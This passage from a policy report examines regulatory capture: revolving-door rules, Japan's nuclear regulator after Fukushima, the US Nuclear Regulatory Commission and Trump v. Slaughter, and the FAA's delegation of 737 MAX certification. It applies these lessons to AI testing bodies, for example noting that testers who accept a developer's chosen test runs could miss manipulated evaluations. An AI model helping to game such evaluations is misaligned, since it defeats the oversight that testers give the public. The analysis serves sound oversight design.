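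Law and Long offer two explanations for why the effect faded. Power companies have thin margins, so regulators must eventually let them pass on rising costs. Companies may also have replaced job offers with other forms of influence, such as campaign contributions and heavier lobbying. Because only industrial customers gained, it is also possible that the laws shifted influence from power companies to large industrial users, which are organized and may still have been able to hire former commissioners.

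Law and Long also looked at 97 commissioners who left office between 1994 and 2005. Those legally barred from working on their previous cases had served about three years less than the others (the average for the whole group was 6.6 years) and were about 40 percentage points less likely to go to the private sector. The bar therefore affected careers, but it may also have left commissions with less experienced members, since commissioners who stay longer accumulate more cases that they can't work on after leaving. Law and Long warn that the sample is small. Commissioners in states with and without the bar may also have differed in ways that the data did not record.

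### When a tough official is the one industry wants

Critics of cooling-off rules argue that the prospect of a private job can make officials stricter. A company facing a complicated rule wants an employee who understands it, and an official can show that understanding by enforcing the rule well. Economists call this the schooling view, because officials treat government service as training.

Several studies support the schooling view. Kalmenovitz and colleagues report in their survey of earlier research that deHaan and colleagues (2015) found aggressive SEC trial lawyers more likely to get private jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) found that lenient bank regulators struggled to get such jobs, and that more people moved between regulators and banks when enforcement was intense. The increase in moves also has a simpler explanation, that banks under pressure need more people who know the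 rules. Agarwal and colleagues found that states were tougher on banks when more of their former examiners went into finance, which also supports the schooling view.

Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who moved between government and industry enforced rules more strictly and managed more complex regulations than those who did not. This is compatible with the payroll study, which Kalmenovitz also led, because officials who hold down their pay to protect a lobbying career may behave differently from the wider group who change sector. In *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, Shive and Forster (2017) found that measures of a financial firm's risk fell in the quarter after it hired a former regulator. This suggests that many firms hired former regulators for their expertise in managing risk, although firms already planning to become more cautious might also have been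 more likely to hire them.

The clearest evidence for capture comes from patent examination. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. Examiners were also more lenient toward other prospective employers, and the leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners. The resulting patents claimed more and were of lower quality, measured by how often later patents cited them. The timing supports the capture explanation, because an examiner's general sympathy for a company should not rise and fall with the job market.

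Differences between the jobs can explain much of the disagreement. A patent examiner decides whether one company gets something valuable, and a patent's weakness may not become apparent for years. An SEC trial lawyer fights cases in public and often moves to a law firm that wants someone who can win. Officials gain most from leniency when the regulated firm does the hiring and few others can judge the decision, and most from toughness when many employers can see it and value the skill behind it.

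Kalmenovitz and colleagues also found that industries lobbying the 33 agencies paid an average of $92,252, compared with $83,635 in industries lobbying the other agencies. The 33 agencies were more likely to have the power to write rules or bring lawsuits without approval from elsewhere in government. Staff with more discretion have more to offer an employer, although the study cannot show which caused which.

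According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025), more than a third of the directors and executives at large US companies who came from government had moved in under two years, and the time between the two jobs differed by agency. Emery and Faccio (2025), in *Exposing the Revolving Door in Executive Branch Agencies*, found that companies won more government contracts after appointing a former official who had left government within the past two years. They attribute this to the official's knowledge. But with simpler contracts, where specialist knowledge should matter less, companies later renegotiated at a cost to the government.

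An AI testing body contains both kinds of job. Developers want researchers who can find ways past their safeguards, so a tester who breaks a model advertises a useful skill, as an SEC trial lawyer does. The manager who decides whether to publish the result and how strongly to word it is closer to the patent examiner, because a delay or a softer phrase benefits one company and outsiders may never notice. Publication affects both incentives. A tester whose reports stay secret can impress only the developer and a few officials, while a published report shows the tester's skill to every possible employer. The order that stopped the US center from publishing therefore weakened one incentive that might have kept its staff tough.

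### Moves between AI companies and government

Some government officials who dealt with AI companies have already gone to work for them. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025, the year after the company agreed to let the institute test its models. Thomas Lind left the national cyber director's office for OpenAI in June 2026. In Britain, Rishi Sunak, who founded the UK's AI Safety Institute as prime minister, became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025. None of these moves is evidence that the official had favored the company.

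There is little systematic evidence on how often officials leave for the AI industry. *Tracking the Revolving Door Between AI and Former Biden Officials* (Beaty, 2026) is a running list kept for the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group. It covers only one administration, and it cannot show how common such moves were because it omits officials who stayed or went elsewhere.

Brookings' *Where do chief AI officers go after federal service?* examined 27 former chief AI officers of federal agencies and found that the job mostly reinforced the careers they already had. GovCIO Media's *A Former CDC AI Chief's Advice for Navigating Careers Beyond Government* describes one such career, that of Travis Hoppe, who spent 15 years in federal service, became the first chief AI officer of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and now holds the same title at GroundVue. These officers manage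 their own agency's use of AI and do not judge developers' models. Officials who judge those models would face greater temptation, so the Brookings finding is weak evidence about them.

Movement from industry into government is at least as important for the testing bodies as movement out, because they need the expertise it brings. AISI's recruits from developers include Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, formerly of OpenAI. Burns and Christiano at the US center also came from developers.

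Cooling-off rules do not address officials who arrive from industry. Federal law forbids officials to work on matters that affect their own finances, so a new recruit with shares in a developer would normally have to sell them or avoid working on its models. But a recruit who has sold every share may still have friends at the company and expect to return. The model of Kalmenovitz and colleagues assumes that people who leave government never come back, which is reasonable for the federal workforce, where only 1.2 percent do. In AI testing, people may move back and forth several times, so an examiner can be both a former and a future employee of the company whose models they test.

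Britain has longer bans but weaker enforcement. Ministers may not lobby the government for two years after leaving office, and the same normally applies to the most senior civil servants. They must also seek advice before accepting a new job. Until October 2025 this came from the Advisory Committee on Business Appointments, which could publish its advice but not block a job or punish anyone who ignored it. The government then abolished the committee and divided its work between the prime minister's independent adviser on ministerial standards and the Civil Service Commission. Former ministers who seriously break the rules can now be asked to repay their severance pay, a mild penalty compared with the American threat of prison. Most AISI researchers are too junior for the two-year ban, and their department decides what conditions to set when they leave.

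### What a ban would cost an AI testing body

A contact ban like the American one would barely restrict a technical researcher, since developers rarely hire researchers to lobby. It would also do little to change how that researcher behaves in office. It matters more for directors and policy staff, whose contacts are part of what a company pays for.

H.R. 9363, the bill to write the US center into law, has no cooling-off rule of its own. But the existing one-year bar would apply to any of its 15 specially hired experts whose pay reached the pay threshold. The bar also covers people whom a company lends to an agency under the federal exchange program, whatever their pay. That would include some people on the "tours of duty" that Michael Kratsios has proposed.

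A ban on taking the job would be much more expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher earns $200,000 at the center and could earn $600,000 at a frontier developer or $300,000 elsewhere. A one-year ban on joining any frontier developer would cost that researcher $300,000. Spread over a three-year stay, that is a pay cut of $100,000 a year, half the government salary. If the center employed 15 such experts and five left each year, compensating them in full would cost $1.5 million a year, or 7.5 percent of the $20 million the bill would authorize annually.

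Without compensation, the center would probably lose many of the candidates it most wants. Kalmenovitz and colleagues' low estimates of lost recruits offer little reassurance, because they concern a ban on contact that officials can avoid by staying under the pay threshold. Their model also counts recruits without measuring their quality. Researchers with the best offers from developers would lose the most from a ban, so the quality of the staff could fall even if every post were filled.

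A narrower ban would normally be less of a burden. A bank examiner barred from one bank could still apply to thousands of others. But only a few companies build frontier models, and a small testing body may need each of its experts to work on all of them. Banning researchers from joining any company whose model they had tested would then bar them from the whole frontier industry. A milder rule, under which staff must report job talks with a developer and step away from its tests, has the same problem. If two or three people on a team of 15 were in talks with one company at once, the team could lose much of the expertise it needs to test that company's next model.

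Other regulators aim their bans at particular risks. Japan has a no-return rule for nuclear officials, and the United States bars former aviation inspectors from representing companies before their old agency for two years. An AI testing body could limit a paid one-year job ban to its director and the few managers who control publication. At the same invented salaries, compensating one of them a year would cost $300,000, or 1.5 percent of the authorized budget. Researchers could move straight to industry, so the body would still depend on publication and outside checks to reveal a test that someone had deliberately made too easy.

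## Nuclear regulators in Japan and the United States

Japan's no-return rule covers officials who leave the nuclear regulator for the part of the government that promotes nuclear power, whereas cooling-off rules cover officials who leave a regulator for industry. Parliament adopted the no-return rule in 2012, the year after an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at the Fukushima Daiichi plant. The United States separated its nuclear regulator from its promoter in 1974, and also protected the regulator's leaders from dismissal. President Trump dismissed one of them anyway in 2025, and in 2026 the Supreme Court removed most of the legal basis for that protection.

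### A safety agency inside the promoting ministry

From 2001 to 2012, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) regulated Japan's reactors. It belonged to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI), which was also responsible for expanding nuclear power. METI rotated its officials through NISA and its other offices every few years, so few stayed at NISA long enough to become experts. An official who challenged a utility could expect to work next with colleagues who wanted that utility's reactors running. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, wrote safety guidelines that were not legally binding.

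Some officials retired to jobs at the power companies, a practice known in Japan as *amakudari*, or "descent from heaven." In 2011 METI counted 68 former officials who had joined power companies over half a century. Toru Ishida, who had run the ministry's energy agency, became an adviser to Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), the owner of Fukushima Daiichi, about two months before the accident. Executives also moved into government, and The Washington Times (2011) described the government's policy as trusting TEPCO without verifying. Still, those 68 moves average only one or two a year, while rotation shaped the career of nearly every METI official at NISA.

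### What parliament's commission found

In 2011 parliament created the National Diet of Japan Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC), its first independent inquiry of this kind. The commission had ten members and could demand documents, and it spent about 900 hours interviewing more than 1,000 people. NAIIC (2012) called the accident man-made and traced it to regulatory capture.

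Its most direct example concerns a station blackout, the loss of all the electric power that keeps a reactor cool, as happened at Fukushima. The Nuclear Safety Commission told utilities that they did not need to plan for a long blackout because one was improbable. It then asked the utilities to write the justification for not planning for one. NISA handed over the evidence only after NAIIC used its legal power to demand it. TEPCO's manual for severe accidents had no instructions for a long blackout.

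*Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), a review of NAIIC's findings co-written by its chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, recounts that NISA let utilities decide whether to prepare for severe accidents. NISA also never made old reactors meet new standards (backfitting). In 2006 the Nuclear Safety Commission tightened its earthquake guide, and NISA told utilities to check existing plants against it. TEPCO's interim reports in 2009 showed that reactors 1 to 4 at Fukushima Daiichi had very limited protection against earthquakes. The company then moved its own deadline for the final report from June 2009 to January 2016. NISA knew that the plant needed reinforcement but tacitly accepted the delay, and TEPCO had not reinforced reactors 1 to 3 when the earthquake struck.

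TEPCO opposed new rules because they would interfere with its operations and weaken its position in lawsuits, and it lobbied against them through the utilities' trade federation. This case comes closer than most to meeting Carpenter and Moss's test for capture. The government's own guidelines set a standard for the public interest, the delays departed from it, and the lobbying shows the utilities' intent. It is least clear how much of the delay the lobbying caused. An agency inside METI might have moved slowly without pressure from utilities, because its parent ministry wanted the reactors running.

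NAIIC did not have some of the evidence, which came out in court between 2017 and 2019. *TEPCO and its governance* (Okuyama, 2026) reports that in spring 2008 a firm working for TEPCO calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 meters could hit the plant, which stood 10 meters above the sea. The calculation used a 2002 forecast from a government earthquake office. TEPCO's civil engineers began studying seawalls and breakwaters. On July 31, Sakae Muto, the deputy head of the nuclear division, decided to keep the old tsunami assumption while an engineering society studied the forecast. One of the engineers' managers regarded this as "buying time." In 2009 the engineers proposed a team drawn from several sections to work on countermeasures, and the company turned that down too.

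TEPCO did not tell NISA about the 15.7-meter wave estimate until March 7, 2011, four days before the tsunami. NISA could have had the calculation done itself from the published forecast. Without its own estimate, even a regulator with no sympathy for the company could not have acted on the figure before TEPCO disclosed it. Separating a regulator from the agency that promotes the industry doesn't give it the technical staff to produce such estimates.

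### The new authority's legal position

In September 2012 the Nuclear Regulation Authority replaced NISA and the Nuclear Safety Commission. It belongs to the Ministry of the Environment, but the law makes it an "Article 3 commission," named after an article of the statute on government organization. It therefore makes decisions in its own name, and the environment minister cannot overrule them.

The prime minister appoints the authority's five commissioners to five-year terms with parliament's consent. The first members served two, three or five years so that later terms would be staggered. The government can remove a commissioner only on grounds listed in the law, such as a criminal conviction or misconduct, but it can decline to reappoint one. In 2014, it replaced Kunihiko Shimazaki, a seismologist who had been strict about earthquake hazards, when his two-year term ended. One of that year's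 new commissioners, the nuclear engineer Satoru Tanaka, had accepted money from the nuclear industry. Neither fact proves that reviews became softer. A single, longer term would remove a commissioner's reason to please the government to win reappointment, though the government would still choose the successor.

The no-return rule bars the authority's staff from transferring to government offices that promote nuclear power. For the first five years the law allowed exceptions where they were unavoidable, for example because of an official's aptitude. The rule still does not cover offices that do not promote nuclear power, so an official can return to another section of METI. It also does not limit transfers into the authority, and in July 2022 officials who had started at METI held all three of the top staff posts for the first time. But under the rule they could not expect their next promotion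 to come from METI's nuclear offices.

In March 2014 the authority absorbed the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, a separate body of engineers that had done technical work for NISA. The merger roughly doubled its staff and gave it more people who could check a utility's calculations.

### What the authority approved and refused

New safety standards took effect in July 2013, including a backfitting requirement that NISA had never imposed. By the end of 2024 the authority had approved 17 reactors, 14 of which had restarted, and refused one. The standards were more demanding than the single refusal suggests. Owners permanently closed eleven other reactors outside Fukushima after the accident, often because refitting an old unit would have cost more than it was worth.

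In November 2024, Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority refused to let Japan Atomic Power, a company owned largely by the big utilities, restart its Tsuruga 2 reactor. The company could not show that the fault beneath the reactor was inactive. The authority had earlier halted its review because the company had rewritten geological records in its application.

In April 2021, after security failures at TEPCO's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant, the authority effectively barred the company from operating it. In 2022 the prime minister named two of the plant's reactors among those he wanted running by the following summer, but the authority did not lift the ban until December 2023.

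In January 2016 a team from the International Atomic Energy Agency found Japan's regulatory framework sound but its inspections weak, concluding that inspectors could not react quickly enough. The team's leader, the French regulator Philippe Jamet, said inspectors should be able to go where they wanted in any plant at any time. Parliament changed the law in 2017, and a new inspection system began in 2020. In 2018 Kurokawa and Ninomiya described the reforms as "cosmetic" and noted that the lower house had called NAIIC's members to only one hearing. They wrote this before the new inspections, the action against TEPCO and the Tsuruga decision.

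The authority handled reactor lifetimes less well. Japanese law had limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20. In 2022 METI wanted to exclude the years that reactors had spent shut down from the limit, so that a reactor idle for ten years could run until 70 years after it opened. A citizens' group revealed in December that the authority's staff had met privately with METI officials at least seven times, starting in July, before the commissioners took up the subject in October. In February 2023 the commissioners voted four to one to change their own rules accordingly. The dissenter, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that no new scientific finding justified the change.

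In its defense, the authority had maintained since 2020 that the government should decide how long Japan uses its reactors, as a matter of energy policy, and that its own job was to check whether aging reactors were safe. It kept that job under the new law. But its staff had discussed the plan with the ministry that promotes nuclear power before telling the public. The no-return rule restricts where people work next but doesn't cover whom they meet, so a duty to record and publish such meetings would have been a better safeguard.

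### How Chubu Electric deceived the authority

In January 2026 Chubu Electric admitted that it might have understated the strongest earthquake shaking that the reactors at its Hamaoka plant must withstand. The plant stands in the expected zone of a major offshore earthquake. The Japan News' *Hamaoka Nuclear Plant Restart Likely Delayed by Improper Earthquake Data* (2026) reported that the Nuclear Regulation Authority had broadly approved the figure in September 2023.

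The company had said that it calculated 20 sets of seismic waves under different conditions and chose the one closest to their average. Lawyers whom the company later hired to investigate found that its employees had instead picked the wave they wanted and then selected 19 others that made it look average, according to Xinhua's *Investigation confirms data fraud by Japanese nuclear plant operator* (2026). Checking the arithmetic would not have revealed this, because the 20 waves in the application were consistent with one another. The authority would have needed to see the discarded waves or generate its own. AI testers who accept a developer's own selection of test runs could miss the same kind of manipulation.

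A whistleblower reported the misconduct to the authority in February 2025. The Japan News' *Japan's Hamaoka Nuclear Plant May See New Screenings amid Data Fraud Scandal* (2026) reports that the authority's staff interviewed the whistleblower and met with Chubu several times, and that the company admitted the misconduct in December. The authority scrapped its review on January 7, 2026, two days after the company's public admission. The lawyers' report in September found improper practices in at least 208 of 225 suspect assessments. World Nuclear News' *Chubu withdraws restart applications for Hamaoka units* (2026) reports that workers had felt pressure from senior management. Chubu withdrew its applications, and its president and chairman resigned. The company submitted an improvement plan in late November.

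This was deception, not capture, and the authority punished it. But the authority still approved a false figure in 2023, after 11 years of independence and nine years of employing in-house engineers. Hiroshi Yamagata, a professor of safety engineering, suggested that misconduct could thrive because few people inside the utility understood this kind of data well enough to check it. The regulator may also have had too few such people.

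### Design or the shock of the accident

Japan redesigned its nuclear regulator within 18 months of the Fukushima accident, the worst nuclear accident in its history, so comparing the regulator's conduct before and after 2012 cannot separate the effect of the redesign from the effect of the accident. Earlier scandals give some evidence of what happens when the regulator is not separated from the ministry. In 1999 an accident at a nuclear fuel plant in Tokaimura killed two workers, and in 2001 the government set up NISA inside METI. In 2002 TEPCO admitted falsifying inspection records, and by the following spring it had shut down all 17 of its reactors for checks. The government still left NISA inside METI. By 2009 NISA was accepting TEPCO's delay of the earthquake review, so the effect of these scandals had evidently worn off. But the Fukushima accident was far larger and might have had a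 longer effect under any design.

In 2000 an engineer who had inspected TEPCO's reactors told the government about the falsified records. Officials gave his name to TEPCO, and two years passed before the public learned of the falsification. In the Hamaoka case, which also involved a whistleblower, the authority investigated, and the public learned in under 11 months.

The 2013 standards were mostly a result of the shock of the accident, since utilities had resisted backfitting for years and parliament accepted it only afterward. Once the standards were law, they no longer depended on public anger. The Tsuruga refusal and the long bar on Kashiwazaki-Kariwa are better evidence that the regulator's design mattered. They came 10 to 13 years after the accident, when the government was pressing for restarts and a regulator inside METI would have had strong reasons to go along. Courts may also have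 helped. A judge shut down two approved reactors at the Takahama plant in 2016, which gave the authority a reason to be careful. The reactor-lifetime meetings show where the design was weak, and the Hamaoka discovery depended on one person speaking up.

Suzuki (2026) warns in *Issues for the Second Independent Accident Investigation* that memories fade after ten years and old habits return. If so, the next decade will be a better test of the design, because memories of the accident will have less influence.

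### The American split and its fees

The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and licensed civilian nuclear power from 1954 until Congress divided it in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and the promotional work eventually passed to the Department of Energy. After the split, regulators no longer worked for officials whose job was to get reactors built, but they still considered owners' costs. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspector general found that concern about those costs helped the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio avoid an early shutdown for inspection in 2001.

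Five commissioners run the American regulator. The president nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms, one of which expires each year. No more than three may belong to the same party. The law allows the president to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office."

| | Japan until 2012 (NISA) | Japan since 2012 | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
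| Place in government | Inside the ministry that promoted nuclear power | Under the environment ministry, but decides in its own name | Separate commission |
| Leaders | Officials chosen by the ministry | Five commissioners with staggered five-year terms | Five commissioners with staggered five-year terms, at most three from one party |
| Removal of leaders | Ordinary ministry transfers | Only on grounds listed in law | By statute only for cause; probably at will since June 2026 |
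| Main source of money | National budget | National budget | Fees on licensees, which Congress approves as part of the yearly budget |
| Staff moves to the promoter | Routine | Barred, with limits | No special bar |

Federal law requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget from the companies it regulates. They pay hourly charges for reviews and a yearly fee, which has recently been more than $5 million for each operating reactor. Constellation, the largest owner, runs about 21 of the country's 94 reactors, so its yearly fees come to more than $105 million, over a tenth of the commission's budget of roughly $950 million. Washington Mutual provided a similar share of the Office of Thrift Supervision's revenue.

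But these fees are compulsory, so Constellation cannot punish a decision by paying a different regulator. An owner can avoid them only by closing the reactor, which means giving up all its income to escape a $5 million charge. The fees do give the industry a shared reason to lobby Congress, which in 2019 capped the yearly fee for existing reactors.

### The executive order and the dismissal of a commissioner

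On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on new reactors within 18 months and on extending the lives of existing ones within 12. It also directed the commission to rewrite its rules, cut staff, and reconsider the assumption that any dose of radiation carries some risk. The stated goal was to raise American nuclear capacity from about 100 gigawatts to 400 by 2050. Another order that day directed the Department of Energy to approve test reactors that would not need a license from the commission. This partly reversed the 1974 split by giving some safety decisions back to a department that promotes nuclear power.

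Some of this came from Congress rather than the White House. In 2024 a large bipartisan majority had told the commission to work faster and to update its mission so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy. If statutes define the public interest, faster licensing is not evidence of capture.

The dismissal of Christopher Hanson differs because it went against a statute. Hanson, a Democrat, joined the commission under Trump in 2020 and chaired it under President Biden, and his term ran until 2029. Trump dismissed him in June 2025 without giving a cause. A White House spokeswoman said that organizations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction." A Republican commissioner, Annie Caputo, left that summer, and by August the commission had three members, the minimum it needs to vote.

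Hanson's dismissal has not been shown to have changed any safety decision, so it does not prove capture by a faction. It more likely influenced the remaining commissioners by showing them that disagreeing with the White House could lead to their removal. The limit of three members per party did not prevent the dismissal, since it restricts whom a president may appoint and does not cover vacancies.

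### Trump v. Slaughter

The Supreme Court decided the legal question in a case about another agency, the Federal Trade Commission. In March 2025 Trump dismissed its two Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, telling them that their service was inconsistent with his priorities. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the law protecting her from removal was unconstitutional.

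Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who needs subordinates to use it. Because they must answer to the president, he reasoned, the president must be able to dismiss them at will. The Court considers the trade commission's powers to write binding rules, decide cases in-house and sue companies to be executive. The Court overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same protection from dismissal.

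Roberts also argued that independence does not keep politics out, because an agency free of the president often becomes more subservient to Congress. The argument has some merit, since an industry can press an agency through the congressional committees that oversee it. In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor replied that independent commissions date from 1887 and that the Constitution never mentions removal. On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court had upheld protection from removal for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the central bank's distinct history. Sotomayor asked why an agency that sets monetary policy should be the exception.

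The Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter* formally covers only the Federal Trade Commission. But the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also writes binding rules, issues licenses and fines companies. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) lists it among the agencies whose members the president may now remove, and a court would probably agree. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) describes laws that protect such commissioners from removal without cause as on "precarious legal footing."

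### What Congress can still protect

Commissioners still have fixed terms, but a term now sets only the latest date by which a commissioner must leave or win reappointment. The Senate can still reject a nominee. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could require a quorum, or more than a simple majority of votes, before a commission acts. On a five-member commission with at most three members from one party, a four-vote rule would require at least one vote from outside the president's party. A president could respond by dismissing the members from outside the party and leaving their seats empty, but the commission would then lack the four votes it needs to act.

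Whether that helps depends on what happens when the agency does nothing. A new reactor cannot operate without a license, so a nuclear commission that cannot vote delays new reactors, which gives the president a reason to fill the seats. If an AI testing body could not vote, it could not publish its reports, but developers could still release their models. A four-vote rule for publication would therefore help anyone who wanted to keep a report from the public. It would make more sense to require four votes to withhold a report.

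The ruling may also let Congress protect the director of an office that only tests AI models. According to the Court, all that is left of *Humphrey's Executor* is the observation that an agency with "no part of the executive power" need not fall under the president's power of removal. A body that measures AI models but cannot issue orders might qualify. But the 1935 decision also described such agencies as outside any executive department, and the US center is part of the Commerce Department, so a separate testing office would have a better claim to a protected director. Congress could also try to protect a director appointed by the Commerce secretary, because the Court did not decide how far Congress may limit the removal of lower-ranking officers, but the logic of the ruling makes that risky.

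Such an office would probably lose its claim to protect its leaders from dismissal if it could compel tests or delay a release, because those are powers over private companies. American lawmakers who want both independence and enforcement would have to split the work, as the British MPs propose, between an office that tests and a regulator that acts on the results. Only the leaders of the testing office might then be protected from dismissal.

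A legal duty to publish would depend less on who is director. The Congressional Research Service notes that the Supreme Court has never questioned Congress's general rules for how agencies carry out their work. If a statute required the office to release a summary of every evaluation by a fixed date, a president could still dismiss the director, but the successor would have the same deadline.

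## The Federal Aviation Administration and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American airliners. Congress largely dropped the promotion of air travel from the agency's mission in 1996, so it did not have the conflict of duties that weakened Japan's old nuclear regulator. But the FAA let Boeing employees make many of the certification decisions on the 737 MAX, and some key FAA engineers did not understand the flight-control software that contributed to two crashes. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed after leaving Addis Ababa in March 2019. The crashes killed all 346 people on board.

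### How delegation works

American law lets the FAA delegate part of the testing and inspection behind a certificate to qualified private people, who usually work for the company that wants the certificate. At Boeing, an engineer paid by the company checks whether a design meets the rules and, if it does, signs on the government's behalf.

For decades the FAA chose these representatives one by one, and its own engineers supervised them. In 2005 it created the Organization Designation Authorization, under which a company runs its own unit of representatives and picks the members. Boeing's unit dates from 2009. Its members reported to Boeing managers and had to try to settle difficult questions inside the unit before going to the FAA's experts.

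The FAA came to rely on delegation mainly because it had so few people. After the second crash, it asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of officials from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, to review how it had certified the aircraft's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), put Boeing's unit at about 1,500 people and the FAA office overseeing it at 45, only 24 of them engineers. They had to approve the work the FAA kept for itself and audit the work it delegated, across five aircraft programs.

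In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told senators that doing all certification work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion, which was about a tenth of the agency's budget. The FAA would also have had to recruit many of those employees on government pay from the same pool of engineers that Boeing hires from.

Congress also wanted more delegation. A law enacted in October 2018, just over three weeks before the Lion Air crash, directed the FAA to reduce certification delays, partly by making full use of its delegation powers.

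### How MCAS changed during certification

The MAX was the twelfth new version of an aircraft that the FAA first certified in 1967, and Boeing was in a hurry to compete with the Airbus A320neo. The MAX's engines were larger than those of the previous 737 and sat in a different position, which affected the plane's stability in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail.

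As first designed, MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the stabilizer by about 0.6 degrees. It acted when both the wing's angle to the oncoming air and the g-force were high. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. So Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds, raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, and dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle sensor could now set off the software, which could repeat the movement. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on the Lion Air flight and four times on the Ethiopian one.

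Boeing's safety case assumed that a pilot would recognize a false activation of MCAS in one second and respond within three more. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees a second, so in four seconds it would move about 1.1 degrees, which a pilot should be able to overcome. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study supporting those times, and noted that the three-second figure dated from the 1960s, when crews watched the autopilot constantly. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and called the result "catastrophic." The revised software could move the stabilizer its full 2.5 degrees in less time than that, just over nine seconds.

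Boeing also used a generous calculation to show that an MCAS failure was rare enough. It classed such a failure as "hazardous," so the probability could be no more than one in ten million. Boeing multiplied the probability of a failure by one in a thousand, a figure for how often the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight range, so the software could fail as often as once in 10,000 and still pass. The panel thought the one-in-a-thousand figure was meant for choosing flight tests and did not belong in the calculation.

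### What the FAA's engineers knew

The FAA delegated about 40 percent of the project's certification plans to Boeing's unit at the start and more as work went on. It first kept the MCAS safety documents for its own review but later delegated those too. Boeing did not update the plans or the early safety assessment when it extended MCAS to low speeds. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design, and the assumptions about pilots stayed in Boeing's internal papers. Much of the other documentation consisted of revisions to documents for the previous 737, so a reader had to piece together a description of MCAS from several files.

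The Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2020) found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the more powerful version of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training did not. Boeing also got the FAA to agree to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

Boeing's unit therefore approved the crucial safety documents, and the FAA issued the certificate on March 8, 2017. In a second review, published in 2021, the Department of Transportation OIG concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the Lion Air crash. *Watchdog highlights ‘weaknesses’ in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) reports that the inspector general also found that an independent reviewer could not have fully understood the software from Boeing's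 assessment. The unit was also not independent enough. World of Aviation reported that one engineer could work on a design for Boeing and then approve it for the FAA.

The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design. The panel thought that if the agency's technical staff had known the details, they would have demanded a separate analysis of this new use of the stabilizer, and that analysis would probably have revealed that the stabilizer could overpower the pilots' controls.

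### Whether the FAA was captured

The House committee's report blamed "regulatory capture" for the FAA's poor oversight. According to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*, Democratic staff wrote the report after reading an estimated 600,000 pages of records, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan."

Boeing's conduct meets part of Carpenter and Moss's test. The company had a strong motive because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the MAX required simulator training. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, it admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group responsible for training requirements. A jury later acquitted one of them.

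Boeing's deception of the FAA suggests that the company expected at least some officials to object if they knew the facts, since it would not have needed to deceive a regulator that was already on its side. Delegation made the deception easier because the FAA depended on Boeing for information and had too few people to notice what was missing. Congress had asked for more delegation, so heavy use of it was consistent with the public interest as statutes defined it.

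The committee's better evidence of capture comes from cases in which the FAA had the information. FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own specialists over protecting the MAX's rudder cables from engine fragments and over lightning protection on the 787.

### The 2020 reform law

In December 2020 Congress passed the *Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act*, which kept delegation but gave the FAA more control over it. Its main provisions appear below, based on the law itself, a summary by the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*, the Eno Center for Transportation's *Year-End Funding Bill Creates New Requirements for Aircraft Certification* and AVweb's *Congress Passes "Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act"*.

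| Weakness | Provision |
|---|---|
| Boeing's unit approved documents on new software | The FAA may not delegate certification of a "novel or unusual design feature" of critical components |
| The company chose the unit's members | From January 2022 the FAA must approve each new member who certifies designs, and it can remove one at any time for any reason |
| Managers put pressure on members | Interfering with a member's duties is unlawful, with penalties |
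| The FAA did not learn how MCAS had changed | Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information |
| Different FAA groups each saw part of the design | Teams from several disciplines must review new products together |
| The FAA had few experts | Congress authorized more than $75 million for technical staff |
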